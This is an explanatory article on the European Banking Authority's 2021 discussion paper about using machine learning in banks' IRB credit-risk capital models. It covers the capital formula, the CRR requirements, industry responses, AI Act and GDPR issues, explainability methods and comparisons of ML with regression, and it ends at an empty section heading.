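# The European Banking Authority's 2021 discussion paper on machine learning in banks' credit-risk capital models

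## The capital rules and the paper's purpose

In November 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models*, on whether banks may use machine learning in the internal models that set their capital for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. The EBA is the European Union agency that drafts detailed banking rules and tries to get supervisors across the Union to apply them in the same way. A bank needs permission to use an internal model from its own supervisor, not from the EBA. For the largest euro-area banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank. The EBA wanted to start a discussion between the banks that might build machine learning models and the supervisors who would have to judge them.

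### Why banks hold capital against loans

Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss. Banks treat this expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and through provisions, which are money set aside for bad loans. They hold capital for years when losses exceed the average. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls this excess the unexpected loss. The note was published by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors whose standards EU law largely follows. The committee reasoned that no bank could charge enough interest to cover all of the unexpected loss. Holding enough capital to cover the loss of every loan at once would be wasteful, but holding too little would leave the bank's creditors exposed. Supervisors therefore choose how often they are willing to let credit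 losses exhaust a bank's capital, and the committee's formula sets this at one year in a thousand.

EU law bases capital requirements on risk weights. A bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that reflects the loan's risk, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital of at least 8% of that sum, with various buffers on top. A €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital if its risk weight is 100% and €4 million if it is 50%.

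Under the standardised approach, a bank takes the weights from tables in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR). Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with supervisory permission calculates them by putting its own risk estimates into a formula prescribed by law. The bank estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within one year. For some types of loan, it may also estimate the loss given default (LGD), the share of the exposure that it would lose after a default. The bank cannot change the formula, so any dispute about an IRB model is about these estimates.

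### How a bank arrives at a PD

A PD model has two functions, risk differentiation and risk quantification. Suppose a bank lends to 2,000 companies. To differentiate risk, it scores them on their debts, profits and payment records, and puts the better half in grade A and the worse half in grade B. This ranks the companies but doesn't yet estimate how likely they are to default. To quantify the risk, the bank looks back over many years and finds that on average 5 of every 1,000 companies in grade A defaulted within a year, and 15 of every 1,000 in grade B. It then sets the PDs at 0.5% for grade A and 1.5% for grade B.

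Either step can go wrong on its own. The sorting may put weak companies in grade A, or it may be sound but the historical data may come from unusually good years, making both PDs too low. The EBA therefore examined the CRR's requirements for each step separately. A bank could use machine learning for the first step and keep using plain averages for the second.

### From PD and LGD to capital

Article 153 of the CRR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), contains the formula for loans to companies. Without the multiplier of 1.06 that the original law applied and the current law has dropped, the risk weight RW is:

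RW = 12.5 × [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − LGD × PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Here N is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and G is its inverse. M is the loan's maturity in years. R is a correlation: it expresses how closely companies' fortunes move with the economy as a whole. Both R and the maturity adjustment b depend on the PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

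b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))²

The core of the formula is a stress calculation. The theory behind it treats a company as in default when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. G(PD) converts the ordinary PD into a threshold for that fall, and G(0.999) stands for an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. N converts the combination into the probability of default in that bad year, and multiplying by LGD gives the loss. The formula then subtracts the expected loss, which provisions should already cover, and the last fraction adjusts for maturity. The factor 12.5, the inverse of 8%, converts an amount of capital into a risk weight.

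The table works this through for a €100 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Chance of default in the bad year | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| Loss in the bad year, as a share of the loan | 6.31% | 8.56% |
| After subtracting the expected loss | 5.86% | 7.66% |
| After the maturity adjustment | 7.39% | 9.19% |
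| Risk weight | 92.3% | 114.9% |
| Capital at 8% | €7.4 million | €9.2 million |

Both risk weights agree with those in the Basel framework's annex, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The LGD of 45% is an assumption. A bank that does not estimate its own LGD now uses 40% for senior unsecured loans to non-financial companies. Because the risk weight is proportional to LGD, using 40% would lower the first risk weight to about 82%.

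A difference of one percentage point in PD therefore changes the capital for this loan by €1.8 million, and nothing later in the formula corrects a PD that is too low. The Basel Committee chose a model in which the capital for a loan depends only on that loan's own risk, whatever else the bank holds. The same proportional error in PD has the largest percentage effect on capital for the safest borrowers. Doubling the PD from 1% to 2% raises the capital by about 24%, but in the annex's figures, doubling it from 0.05% to 0.10% raises the risk weight from 19.65% to 29.65%, an increase of about 51%.

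The sorting step also affects capital. If the €100 million is spread evenly over the 2,000 companies, a bank that could not tell them apart would give each one a PD of 1% and hold €7.4 million. With two grades, the risk weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* are 69.61% for a PD of 0.5% and 105.59% for a PD of 1.5%. They average 87.6%, so the bank holds €7.0 million, although the companies and the number of defaults are the same. The saving arises because the risk weight rises more and more slowly as the PD goes up, so a model that separates good borrowers from bad ones more sharply will tend to reduce capital. That is a legitimate reward for better information. But a model may also overfit, which means that it fits the development data so closely that it does worse on new borrowers. The bank can then get the saving even though the separation is partly false.

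### The floors

The 2024 amendment, CRR3 (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), sets minimum values for the inputs, including a PD of 0.05% for companies and an LGD of 25% for unsecured loans to them. It also stops banks from using their own LGD estimates for large companies and financial institutions. Finally, it adds an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. A lower percentage applies during a transition (55% in 2026), and the full 72.5% applies from 2030.

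If a model put a company's PD at 0.03%, the bank would now have to enter 0.05%. With the example's other inputs, this would raise the risk weight from 14.44% to 19.65%. The European Union justified the input floors partly by the model risk that comes from wrong specification, measurement error and too little data. The output floor applies to the bank as a whole. Where it already determines a bank's capital requirement, a more accurate model saves no capital, so the bank would need another reason to build one, such as better lending decisions.

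### What the EBA means by machine learning

The EBA began with a broad definition from an international standard on IT governance, which covers any process "using algorithms rather than procedural coding that enables learning from existing data" to predict outcomes. Even linear regression counts as machine learning (ML) under that definition. People in finance usually use the term more narrowly, and the paper does too. It uses ML to mean models that have many parameters and can reflect non-linear relations between variables. Because they have many parameters, these models need a large volume of data, which may include unstructured material such as reports or images.

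A parameter is a number that the algorithm fits to the data. A logistic regression on ten risk drivers (the input variables of a credit model) has eleven parameters, while a deep neural network can have millions. A relation is non-linear when, for example, a rise in a company's debt ratio from 80% to 90% increases its credit risk much more than a rise from 20% to 30%.

The EBA focused the discussion paper on models more complex than ordinary regression because these are the hardest to understand and to use for regulatory capital. An analyst can see from a simple regression how much each risk driver contributes to the score. The EBA's follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), notes that most banks already use some variant of ordinary regression in their IRB models.

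The EBA admitted that the boundary is not sharp. A regression becomes harder to interpret as the modeller adds squares and products of variables, and at some point it is no easier to interpret than the models the paper is about. The EBA listed characteristics for judging complexity, such as the number of parameters and the amount of data a model needs, but set no thresholds. A bank whose regression has forty interaction terms cannot tell from the definition whether the paper covers its model, and would be unwise to assume that it doesn't because the model is called a regression. In the follow-up report, the EBA also warned that its definition may differ from the one in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

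### What the paper contains and what it is for

The discussion paper has three main parts after an introduction. The first defines ML, briefly explains how algorithms learn from data, and surveys where banks already used ML in credit risk. The second covers the challenges and possible benefits, with references to individual CRR articles. The third contains the recommendations, which the EBA framed as principles. It declined to list which types of model would be acceptable for which purposes. Throughout the text, the EBA put seventeen questions to the industry, ranging from whether a bank uses ML in IRB models to whether it has concerns about the recommendations. The EBA acknowledged that ethics, consumer protection and data protection also matter to decisions about using ML, but it limited its analysis to the CRR.

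The EBA wrote the paper partly because IRB models in 2021, by its account, did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Regulators had spent the intervening time making banks' estimates comparable, for instance through a common definition of default. In 2019, banks had told the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, that they were unsure whether supervisors would approve ML models. The EBA wanted a shared reading of the rules, so that capital requirements would remain prudent and "harmonised across Europe". If one supervisor accepts a model that gives the borrower of the €100 million loan a PD of 1%, and another insists on a method that gives 2%, two banks with the same loan hold capital that differs by almost a quarter.

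### Dates and legal force

The discussion paper grew out of the EBA's report on big data and advanced analytics in banking, published on 13 January 2020, which named data management, technological infrastructure, governance and analytics methodology as the foundations for such tools. The EBA published the discussion paper on 11 November 2021. On its consultation page, *Discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2021), it invited interested parties to an online hearing on 16 December 2021 and set 11 February 2022 as the deadline for comments. It received 14 responses, and respondents broadly supported its recommendations. The EBA (2023) reiterated those recommendations when it announced the follow-up report on 4 August 2023.

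According to its disclaimer, the discussion paper's views are preliminary and do not bind the EBA in any later guidance. They therefore do not bind banks either. The EBA's announcement made the paper's authority easier to overstate by describing the aim as setting "supervisory expectations" (EBA, 2021).

The 2023 report is firmer in substance, since the EBA wrote that banks can use the recommendations as a basis for developing ML models. But it is still a report, not a technical standard, which becomes law once the European Commission adopts it, or a set of formal guidelines, with which banks and supervisors must make every effort to comply. The annex that reprints the recommendations also softens some of them. The EBA wrote in 2021 that institutions "should avoid" needless complexity, and changed this in 2023 to "are recommended to avoid". It made the same change to the sentences on what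 a summary document for users describes and on what staff who exercise judgement need to understand, but not throughout. Model parameters still "should generally be stable", for example, and the passage on model changes became more specific, with references to the binding regulation on that subject.

The paper's softer wording does not change the CRR's requirements. A supervisor cannot refuse a model merely because the bank departed from a recommendation. But many of the recommendations explain how to meet an article of the CRR, and a model that does not meet the article will not get permission. A bank that does not follow such a recommendation has to show that it meets the same legal requirement in another way.

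## Deciding where to use machine learning and on what data

### What banks were doing in 2021

When the discussion paper came out, many banks used ML to decide whom to lend to, but few used it to calculate capital. The EBA (2021) based its account of banks' practice on two reports on ML in credit risk that the Institute of International Finance (IIF) produced in 2018 and 2019. In the 2019 report, banks most commonly used ML for credit decisions and pricing, followed by monitoring existing loans and recovering bad ones. They avoided it for capital requirements, stress tests and provisions. The EBA compared the two reports and concluded that banks had deliberately moved ML away from regulatory uses, apparently because the rules require capital models to be intuitive, plausible and based on economic theory.

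Banks' overall adoption of ML in credit risk modelling and management nearly doubled between the two surveys, according to the IIF's reply to the consultation, *EBA Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022). Most of that was in consumer lending, where banks have large volumes of standardised data. Only officials and participating firms can read the detailed reports, so an outsider cannot tell how many banks had withdrawn a working capital model and how many had only dropped plans for one.

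The EBA described four uses of ML that already complied with the CRR's rules for IRB models:

- Challenger models, which a bank builds to test its approved model and does not use to set capital.
- Data preparation, such as cleaning and exploring large datasets.
- Variable selection, in which an algorithm searches a dataset for risk drivers, or combinations of them, that help to predict default.
- A module that moves a borrower up or down from the PD grade a traditional model has assigned, for example on the basis of text mining, which extracts information from written documents.

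A bank can do the first three and still calculate its ratings with an ordinary regression. An ML module is different because its output changes the borrower's grade, and therefore the capital the bank must hold. The EBA wanted supervisors to apply the requirements proportionately, paying less attention to ML that only supports a traditional model. If a bank uses ML in one module, the recommendations apply to that module.

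The EBA expected machine learning to bring the widest range of benefits in risk differentiation. It might separate good from bad borrowers more accurately, find risk drivers that experts had missed and suggest better ways to divide a portfolio. It might also reveal patterns in how banks recover money after a default, detect outliers and errors in data, value collateral and identify adverse scenarios for stress tests.

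### What the consultation can show

Eight of the 14 responses came from associations and six from individual institutions and advisory firms. Three were confidential. The EBA lists the other eleven on its website. They came from all eight associations, the consultancies Mazars and Prometeia, and one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, so at most four of the 14 responses came from individual banks.

The EBA reported in 2023 that most institutions that used or intended to use ML were applying it to probability of default (PD) models, mainly for risk differentiation. Institutions mentioned random forests and gradient boosting for choosing risk drivers. Both combine many decision trees, which sort borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages trees grown on random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. Very few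 institutions used unstructured data. Institutions saw little business need for it and had trouble storing it, interpreting it and ensuring its quality.

The sample is too small to estimate what share of EU banks uses ML, and "some members" in an association's reply could mean two banks or forty. The replies also overlap. The European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB, 2022) and another association's unsigned *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* report in nearly the same words that regression already predicts PD very well on existing portfolios, so the two reports should count as closer to one observation than two.

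The EBA could check the replies on one use, collateral valuation, against what supervisors reported. Only a few respondents said they used ML for this, and they used it for real estate. Supervisors in several countries thought the use was more common and knew of projects that banks were already implementing. The consultation is therefore good evidence that a use exists, but a small number of reports is only weak evidence that the use is rare.

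More recent figures do not show how common ML is in capital models. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. But these figures cover AI used for any purpose, so a bank could be among the 92% without using ML in its IRB models.

### Cases from the responses

Intesa Sanpaolo's *EBA Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022) gives the clearest example. In 2021, the Italian bank's supervisor approved a rating model for small businesses that had some components built with machine learning. In early 2022, the bank was awaiting a decision on a similar model for retail customers. It used gradient boosting to build scores from new data sources, after comparing it with logistic regression and random forests. It used machine learning only for risk differentiation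 and avoided unstructured data. It also chose portfolios that had enough borrowers to train a model and a largely automated rating process, where staff rarely override the result. The bank found gradient boosting the most accurate and stable method it tried, but published no figures, so it is hard to say how much the added complexity helped.

An unsigned *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, evidently from Prometeia, describes a design that several banks were using in lending and a few in capital models. An algorithm sorts current-account and credit-card payments into categories using the short description attached to each payment. A separate module turns the categories into risk drivers, and the bank adds the module's score to its traditional PD model. If the supervisor objects, the bank can switch off the module and keep the rest.

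Large companies seldom default but file long reports, and one bank uses machine learning to assess the written parts of annual reports within an approved corporate rating system, according to the Association for Financial Markets in Europe's *Response to Discussion Paper Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022). Another member of the association had built a neural network as a challenger to a new probability-of-default model for unsecured retail loans. The French Banking Federation (2022) reports that a French bank was considering a random forest to predict which defaulted borrowers would recover, because logistic regression and a single decision tree had both performed poorly.

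These cases suggest that a bank should look first at a portfolio that its present model ranks badly, or at a source of information that a regression cannot easily use. Where regression works well, the gain from ML may be negligible. According to the unsigned association reply, hybrid methods, which use ML to construct risk drivers for a regression, often separate risky borrowers from safe ones no better than established methods do. The EBA also recommends against using unstructured data when conventional data predict about as well.

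### Why more banks did not apply

In their replies, banks repeated doubts from 2019 about what supervisors would accept. AFME argued that without clear criteria or precedents, ML was a questionable use of resources. Many banks were also rebuilding their IRB models on timetables agreed with supervisors, and a more complex method could make them miss a deadline. Prometeia knew of several banks that were developing or even finishing ML models while they waited for guidance or for the results of the first movers. The EACB feared that banks would spend money on ML just after paying for changes to their IRB models.

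According to a Bank of Spain paper cited by AFME, gradient boosting would reduce IRB capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. A saving that large explains the banks' interest and gives supervisors a reason to ask whether the model's extra accuracy will last. The FBF expected CRR3 to limit the gains.

Still, unclear criteria cannot be the whole explanation, since Intesa Sanpaolo obtained an approval in 2021, well before the EBA confirmed its recommendations in August 2023. Banks also disagreed on the remedy. AFME wanted the EBA to specify how much explanation is enough, whereas Intesa Sanpaolo warned that ML-specific rules could prevent its use. The associations were also lobbying, and a bank loses nothing by blaming the supervisor when it drops a project that it might have rejected anyway. For portfolios with few defaults or an already accurate regression, the lack of a business case seems the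 more likely reason.

### The five-year minimum

The CRR's data requirements help explain why banks use ML for risk differentiation and leave risk quantification to simpler methods. Under Article 180, a bank must estimate the PD of each grade from a long-run average of one-year default rates, with at least five years of data from at least one source. Article 181 sets a minimum of five years for LGD, rising to seven for loans to companies. Newer kinds of data often do not go back that far. One respondent told the EBA that this was why ML suited risk differentiation, which can use a shorter history. The EBA itself thought that risk quantification does not need complex techniques.

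The bank that sorts 2,000 companies into grades A and B might have payment data for only the last three years, which were good ones. An ML model trained on those data produces two grades of equal size with yearly default rates of 0.4% and 1.2%, or 0.8% overall. The bank's default records cover ten years and show an average of 1%. A simple solution is to keep the model's ranking but scale both rates up by a quarter to match the ten-year average, which gives PDs of 0.5% and 1.5%.

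This calculation assumes that companies in grade B were also three times as likely to default as those in grade A during the earlier years. The bank cannot check this because it has no payment data from those years to grade the companies. A short history therefore leaves some doubt about the PDs even if the bank quantifies them with plain averages, and a supervisor can reasonably ask for evidence that the ranking would have held in a recession.

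Prometeia had seen no bank use ML for quantification. AFME was inconsistent in its reply, listing no current use of ML for quantification but saying elsewhere that some members had used it for both steps.

The number of defaults in the data matters as well as the number of years it covers. AFME pointed out that wholesale portfolios contain few defaults, so an algorithm has little to learn from. Retail and small-business loans are a more natural place to start.

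### Vetting the data

Article 174(b) of the CRR requires a bank to have a process for checking that a model's input data are accurate, complete and appropriate. This is more work for payment records than for a company's balance sheet. In its reply, Prometeia mentions transfers between accounts with the same owner, which a poorly built model could count as income or spending. The bank also has to reconcile payments with account balances and test whether the algorithm has categorised them correctly. If the bank uses web data and cannot store them as they stood when it built the model, nobody can later reproduce the result.

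The EBA warned that using the score from one ML model as a risk driver in another could create feedback loops. Prometeia raised a related concern about using the same payment data to estimate both PD and LGD. The two estimates may then move together, which the capital formula accounts for only by requiring an LGD that reflects an economic downturn. The bank could hold too little capital even if each model looks sound when tested separately.

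Even accurate data may cover the wrong borrowers. Article 174(c) requires the data behind a model to represent the bank's actual borrowers or exposures. Article 179(1)(d) adds that the loans in the estimation data, and the lending standards at the time, must be comparable with the bank's own. For example, a bank has detailed payment data only for customers who use its accounts. If it also lends through brokers to people who bank elsewhere, a model trained on account holders may be inaccurate for those borrowers.

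External data can fill such a gap or make it worse. The EBA recommends that a bank using external data measure the model's performance on its own customers alone, since good results on the combined data could hide poor results on the bank's own loans. Prometeia would test every candidate risk driver for representativeness and exclude those that fail. The EBA also suggests using unsupervised machine learning, which looks for patterns without using information on which borrowers defaulted, to compare the development data with the current portfolio.

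### Keeping personal data

The EBA worried in 2021 that banks might have trouble keeping five years of data on individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Most respondents saw no conflict, because they regarded the requirements of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) as a valid reason to keep the data. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group (ESBG, 2022) added that the same question arises with traditional models.

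That answer is convincing for the five-year minimum but less so for much longer periods. Some French banks told the FBF that keeping 20 years of data can be hard to justify without full anonymisation, which they cannot do because auditors need to trace each record to a person. Article 180 requires a bank to use a longer history if it is available and relevant, but it is less clear whether the article also entitles the bank to keep the data so that they remain available. The EBA reported the banks' interpretation without endorsing it. Another unsigned *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, from an audit and consulting firm that must be Mazars, noted that an LGD model may lose data it needs if customers invoke their right to be forgotten.

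Unstructured data create a problem more specific to ML because they can contain sensitive information that is hard to find. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of such information, which includes health, religion and ethnic origin. A bank can leave a column labelled "religion" out of a dataset, but a payment description may reveal a donation to a church or a bill from a clinic. Some banks expected to need extra time and expertise to find such information. In 2023 the EBA pointed to a draft consumer credit directive that would prohibit lenders from using these categories of data, or data from social networks, to assess a consumer's creditworthiness.

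### The use test and the AI Act

A rule about lending can affect a capital model because of the use test. This test, in Article 144(1)(b) of the CRR, requires the ratings and loss estimates that a bank uses for capital to also play an essential role in its credit approval and risk management. It is meant to stop banks from maintaining a model only to reduce their capital requirements. Prometeia observed that banks were increasingly using ML for lending and older models for capital, and thought this widening gap put compliance with the use test at risk. A bank can close the gap by using one model for both, as Intesa Sanpaolo does, but that model must then satisfy the rules on both lending and capital.

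The second set includes the AI Act, which classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Banks may use these systems if they meet requirements such as those on documentation, data governance and human oversight. The category does not cover loans to companies. AFME asked for IRB models to be excluded, arguing that they do not affect lending decisions. This argument is hard to reconcile with the use test, which requires IRB models to affect those decisions.

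In 2023 the EBA argued, more convincingly, that the high-risk category is meant for systems that control a person's access to credit, so the AI Act does not apply directly to a model when it is used to calculate capital. It acknowledged that the Act could have substantial indirect effects if supervisors read the use test as requiring one rating per borrower. Lawmakers accepted the first point in recital 58 of the final Act, which says that systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. The Act could still affect a capital model indirectly when a bank also uses it to decide on loans to individuals.

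Some of the AI Act's duties affect the model more than others. In a preliminary comparison, the EBA found that banking law already covered most of the Act's requirements or was consistent with them. Others, such as keeping technical documentation for ten years, add paperwork without affecting the ratings. The EBA was less sure about the duties to test for bias and prevent harm to fundamental rights. It argued that a sound model does not discriminate merely by distinguishing people by credit risk. But it conceded that capital rules were not designed to detect unlawful discrimination, so a model can pass every IRB test and still raise a problem under the AI Act. When a non-financial variable helps to predict default, the EBA expects the bank to find out why and consider whether a financial variable would work as well.

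The EBA completed a fuller mapping in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking and payments law and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* explains that the duties to monitor a system, keep logs and report incidents complement what banks already do. However, a bank that meets the CRR does not automatically meet the Act. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* points out that the Act does not treat compliance with banking law as sufficient for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even though banking law already regulates all three. A bank that has vetted its data under Article 174 can reuse the evidence but must still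 check it against the Act's own requirements.

Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, the duties for credit scoring would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A bank should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text rather than in the original Act or older guides. The Act covers models already in use before that date only if the bank significantly changes their design afterwards.

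## Explaining the model to users, managers and supervisors

A model can rank borrowers well and still fail to get permission, because the CRR is based on the assumption that people at the bank understand how the model rates borrowers. Several articles of the regulation contain duties that depend on explainability, although no separate article covers it. The EBA reviewed these articles in 2021 to find where an opaque model would cause problems.

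### The duties that depend on understanding

Article 171 governs how a bank assigns borrowers to grades. The criteria must be detailed enough to put similar borrowers in the same grade, and the documentation must let an outsider understand an assignment, reproduce it and judge whether it is appropriate. If the model is a regression on ten risk drivers, a supervisor can look at the ten weights to see why a company received its grade. A decision tree with two levels of questions is also easy to follow, since it can give at most four predictions. A tree with ten levels can give up to 1,024, and gradient boosting adds up many trees. A supervisor with the code and the data can still reproduce the grade, but judging whether it is appropriate is harder because the economic link between the inputs and the result may be unclear.

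Article 174(e) requires a bank to complement a statistical model with human judgement. Article 172(3) requires it to document when staff may override a rating and to record each override. While building the model, experts have to judge whether each risk driver affects the rating in a way that makes economic sense. Once the model is in use, a credit officer may learn that a company has just lost its biggest customer. The officer should downgrade the company only if the rating does not already reflect the loss, for example through lower payments into the company's account. If nobody can tell whether it does, the bank may count the loss twice or miss it.

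Under Article 175, a bank must document the theory, assumptions and mathematical basis of a statistical model, and the circumstances in which it works poorly. For a regression, the theory may be as simple as "companies with more debt have less room for a bad year". An algorithm that searches thousands of combinations of variables starts without a theory, so the bank has to find economic reasons for the results afterwards. The EBA added that staff cannot document a model's weaknesses unless they fully understand what it can and cannot do.

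Article 179(1)(a) requires estimates to be plausible, intuitive and based on the material drivers of risk. A flexible model might learn that risk falls when the debt ratio rises from 70% to 75%, only because few companies in that range happened to default. A regression with a single weight for the debt ratio cannot produce such a dip. A bank using the flexible model must be able to find the dip and either justify it or remove it.

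Article 189 requires the management body, or a committee it designates, and senior management to approve all material aspects of the rating process. They need a general understanding of the rating systems and a detailed understanding of the management reports about them. They remain responsible for the algorithm but don't have to follow it step by step. They depend more on other people's summaries as the model becomes more complex.

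### Five kinds of explanation

The EBA listed five groups of techniques for explaining a complex model. Most work by varying the inputs and recording how the prediction changes.

- Graphical tools plot the prediction against one risk driver. For a partial dependence plot, the bank sets every company's debt ratio to 50%, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this at 60%, 70% and so on. An individual conditional expectation plot does the same for one company.
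- Feature importance measures rank the risk drivers by how much the whole model relies on each. One common method shuffles a driver's values among the companies and measures how much accuracy drops.
- Shapley values take the difference between one prediction and the average, and divide it among the risk drivers.
- Local explanations approximate the model near one company with something simpler. LIME fits a small regression to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the company. The anchors method looks for a rule, such as "recent arrears and a debt ratio above 80%", under which the prediction hardly ever changes.
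- Counterfactual explanations find the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the result. For example, the company would have been in grade A with a debt ratio of 65%.

The EBA warned that each technique explains the model only partly and that its usefulness varies greatly from case to case. The techniques rest on mathematical assumptions, and some are hard to implement or need a lot of computing power. A partial dependence plot, for instance, can hide opposite effects. If more debt raises the predicted risk of small companies and lowers that of large ones, the plot may be flat because it shows the average effect. It may also rely on companies that could not exist, such as one with very high debt and almost no interest to pay.

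### A Shapley example

Suppose a model's average probability of default (PD) is 2%. For one company, the prediction is 5% using only its debt ratio, 4% using only its arrears and 9% using both. When the calculation leaves a driver out, it averages over other companies' values for that driver. Each driver's contribution depends on which driver is added first, so the method averages the contribution over both orders.

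| Order | Debt ratio adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 9 − 5 = 4 points |
| Arrears first | 9 − 4 = 5 points | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Average | 4 points | 3 points |

The contributions of 4 and 3 points add up to 7, the difference between the company's 9% and the average of 2%. This makes Shapley values convenient for a credit officer, who can see how much of the rating comes from each driver.

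However, the method loses some information. The debt ratio alone adds 3 points and the arrears alone add 2. The other 2 points arise only because the company has both problems, and the method splits them evenly between the two. An officer who sees only the final contributions would not know that the combination is especially risky.

Shapley values also don't show the economic cause of a company's risk. The company may have high debt and arrears because it lost its biggest customer. If it borrowed from its owner to clear the arrears, its predicted PD might fall even though the business was no safer. An association argued in its unsigned *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that explanation tools can expose an implausible model but cannot sufficiently explain a model, because the models are usually not causal. A bank has reason to investigate if the Shapley values show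 that more debt generally lowers the predicted PD, but a model that shows the expected direction has only passed a basic check.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of drivers. Two drivers give four combinations of known and unknown values, but thirty give more than a billion, so software has to use methods that avoid evaluating every combination. If a bank uses ML only to sort companies into grades, the Shapley values explain the score behind a company's grade but not the grade's PD.

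### What the EBA recommends

The EBA first recommends that staff who develop, control and validate the model have the skills to judge its risk drivers and the economic reasoning behind the model as a whole. It suggests in-depth technical training for them. Senior managers and the management body need high-level documentation that identifies the main drivers of the grades and, where relevant, explains how machine learning affects risk quantification.

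For each risk driver, the bank should analyse how the prediction changes when only that driver changes, and how much weight it has overall. It should also assess whether the relationship between the driver and the prediction makes economic sense. The bank should then explain the key drivers and main relationships simply in a summary document for everyone involved, including the staff who use the ratings.

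Changing one driver at a time can miss interactions between drivers, which Shapley values also hide. In the example, the debt ratio adds 3 points without the arrears and 5 points with them. A bank that chooses ML because it captures interactions should describe the most important ones in the summary document, even though the EBA does not specifically ask for this.

Staff who override ratings should understand how the model behaves in each case. They should consider only information that the automatic rating does not sufficiently reflect.

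The EBA also recommends avoiding complexity that "is not justified by a significant improvement in the predictive capacities". A bank should leave out drivers that add little information and choose a simpler method if it gives similar results. But the EBA does not set a threshold for "significant" or say how to measure predictive capacity. In a portfolio of a million loans, a tiny gain can be statistically significant but make no practical difference. A bank and its supervisor could therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether the model is too complex.

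### How much better complex models predict

The capital saving of 12.4% to 17% that AFME cited comes from Alonso and Carbó (2021), *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, which compared six methods on data from a large Spanish bank. They found that ML methods predicted default better than ordinary logistic regression. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, did particularly well. They also varied the amount of data and the number of variables, and found that part of the advantage came from the method itself. But deep neural networks did not necessarily predict better than simpler ML methods.

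To estimate the capital effect, Alonso and Carbó trained the models on about 60,000 loans and predicted PDs for another 15,000. They sorted these loans into 50 groups by predicted PD, then merged groups until the risk was similar within each group and different between them. This left eight groups for XGBoost and six for Lasso, a logistic regression that shrinks less useful weights towards zero. Lasso also put a disproportionate number of loans at a PD of around 1.5%. XGBoost's finer separation reduced capital, as finer separation did for the bank with grades A and B.

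XGBoost's PDs were closer to the observed default rates than Lasso's, so at least part of the finer separation was real. But the test loans came from the same dataset as the training loans, so the results give little evidence about how the model would perform in a different economy.

Newer research shows how much the gain depends on the data and the comparison model. It often measures prediction by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

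*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) studied retail borrowers of the Danish lender Nykredit. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8902 and XGBoost 0.8940. Out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost would rank only 38 more pairs correctly than logistic regression.

The researchers also built a third model, a logistic regression that uses how a borrower's account changes over time. Most credit models reduce a month of transactions to one number, which hides whether a borrower spends the whole salary in the first few days. The third model keeps the balance and credit limit at the end of each banking day, and lines up the days so that paydays coincide. Its AUC was 0.8996, higher than XGBoost's, and an analyst can still read its weights. It also outperformed ordinary logistic regression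 on borrowers from 2021 to 2024, after the period used to build it. A bank in this position could gain more from better use of its data than from a more complex algorithm.

The gain was much larger in a benchmark of 19 public datasets from the company zypl.ai. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, report an average AUC of 0.785 for boosted trees and 0.725 for logistic regression when they split the data at random. Boosted trees had a smaller lead when the models could learn only from loans whose outcomes were already known, as is closer to a bank's real situation. The benchmark also excludes datasets with default rates below 3%, so it is a weak guide for safer portfolios, such as the 2,000 companies with an average default rate of 1%.

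*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) also found that random forests and boosting consistently beat logistic regression. It is therefore fairly well established that these methods predict default better, but how much better is still uncertain. To justify a complex model, a bank needs to compare it with a carefully built simple model on its own borrowers, because beating a poor regression proves little.

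### What banks use and what they dispute

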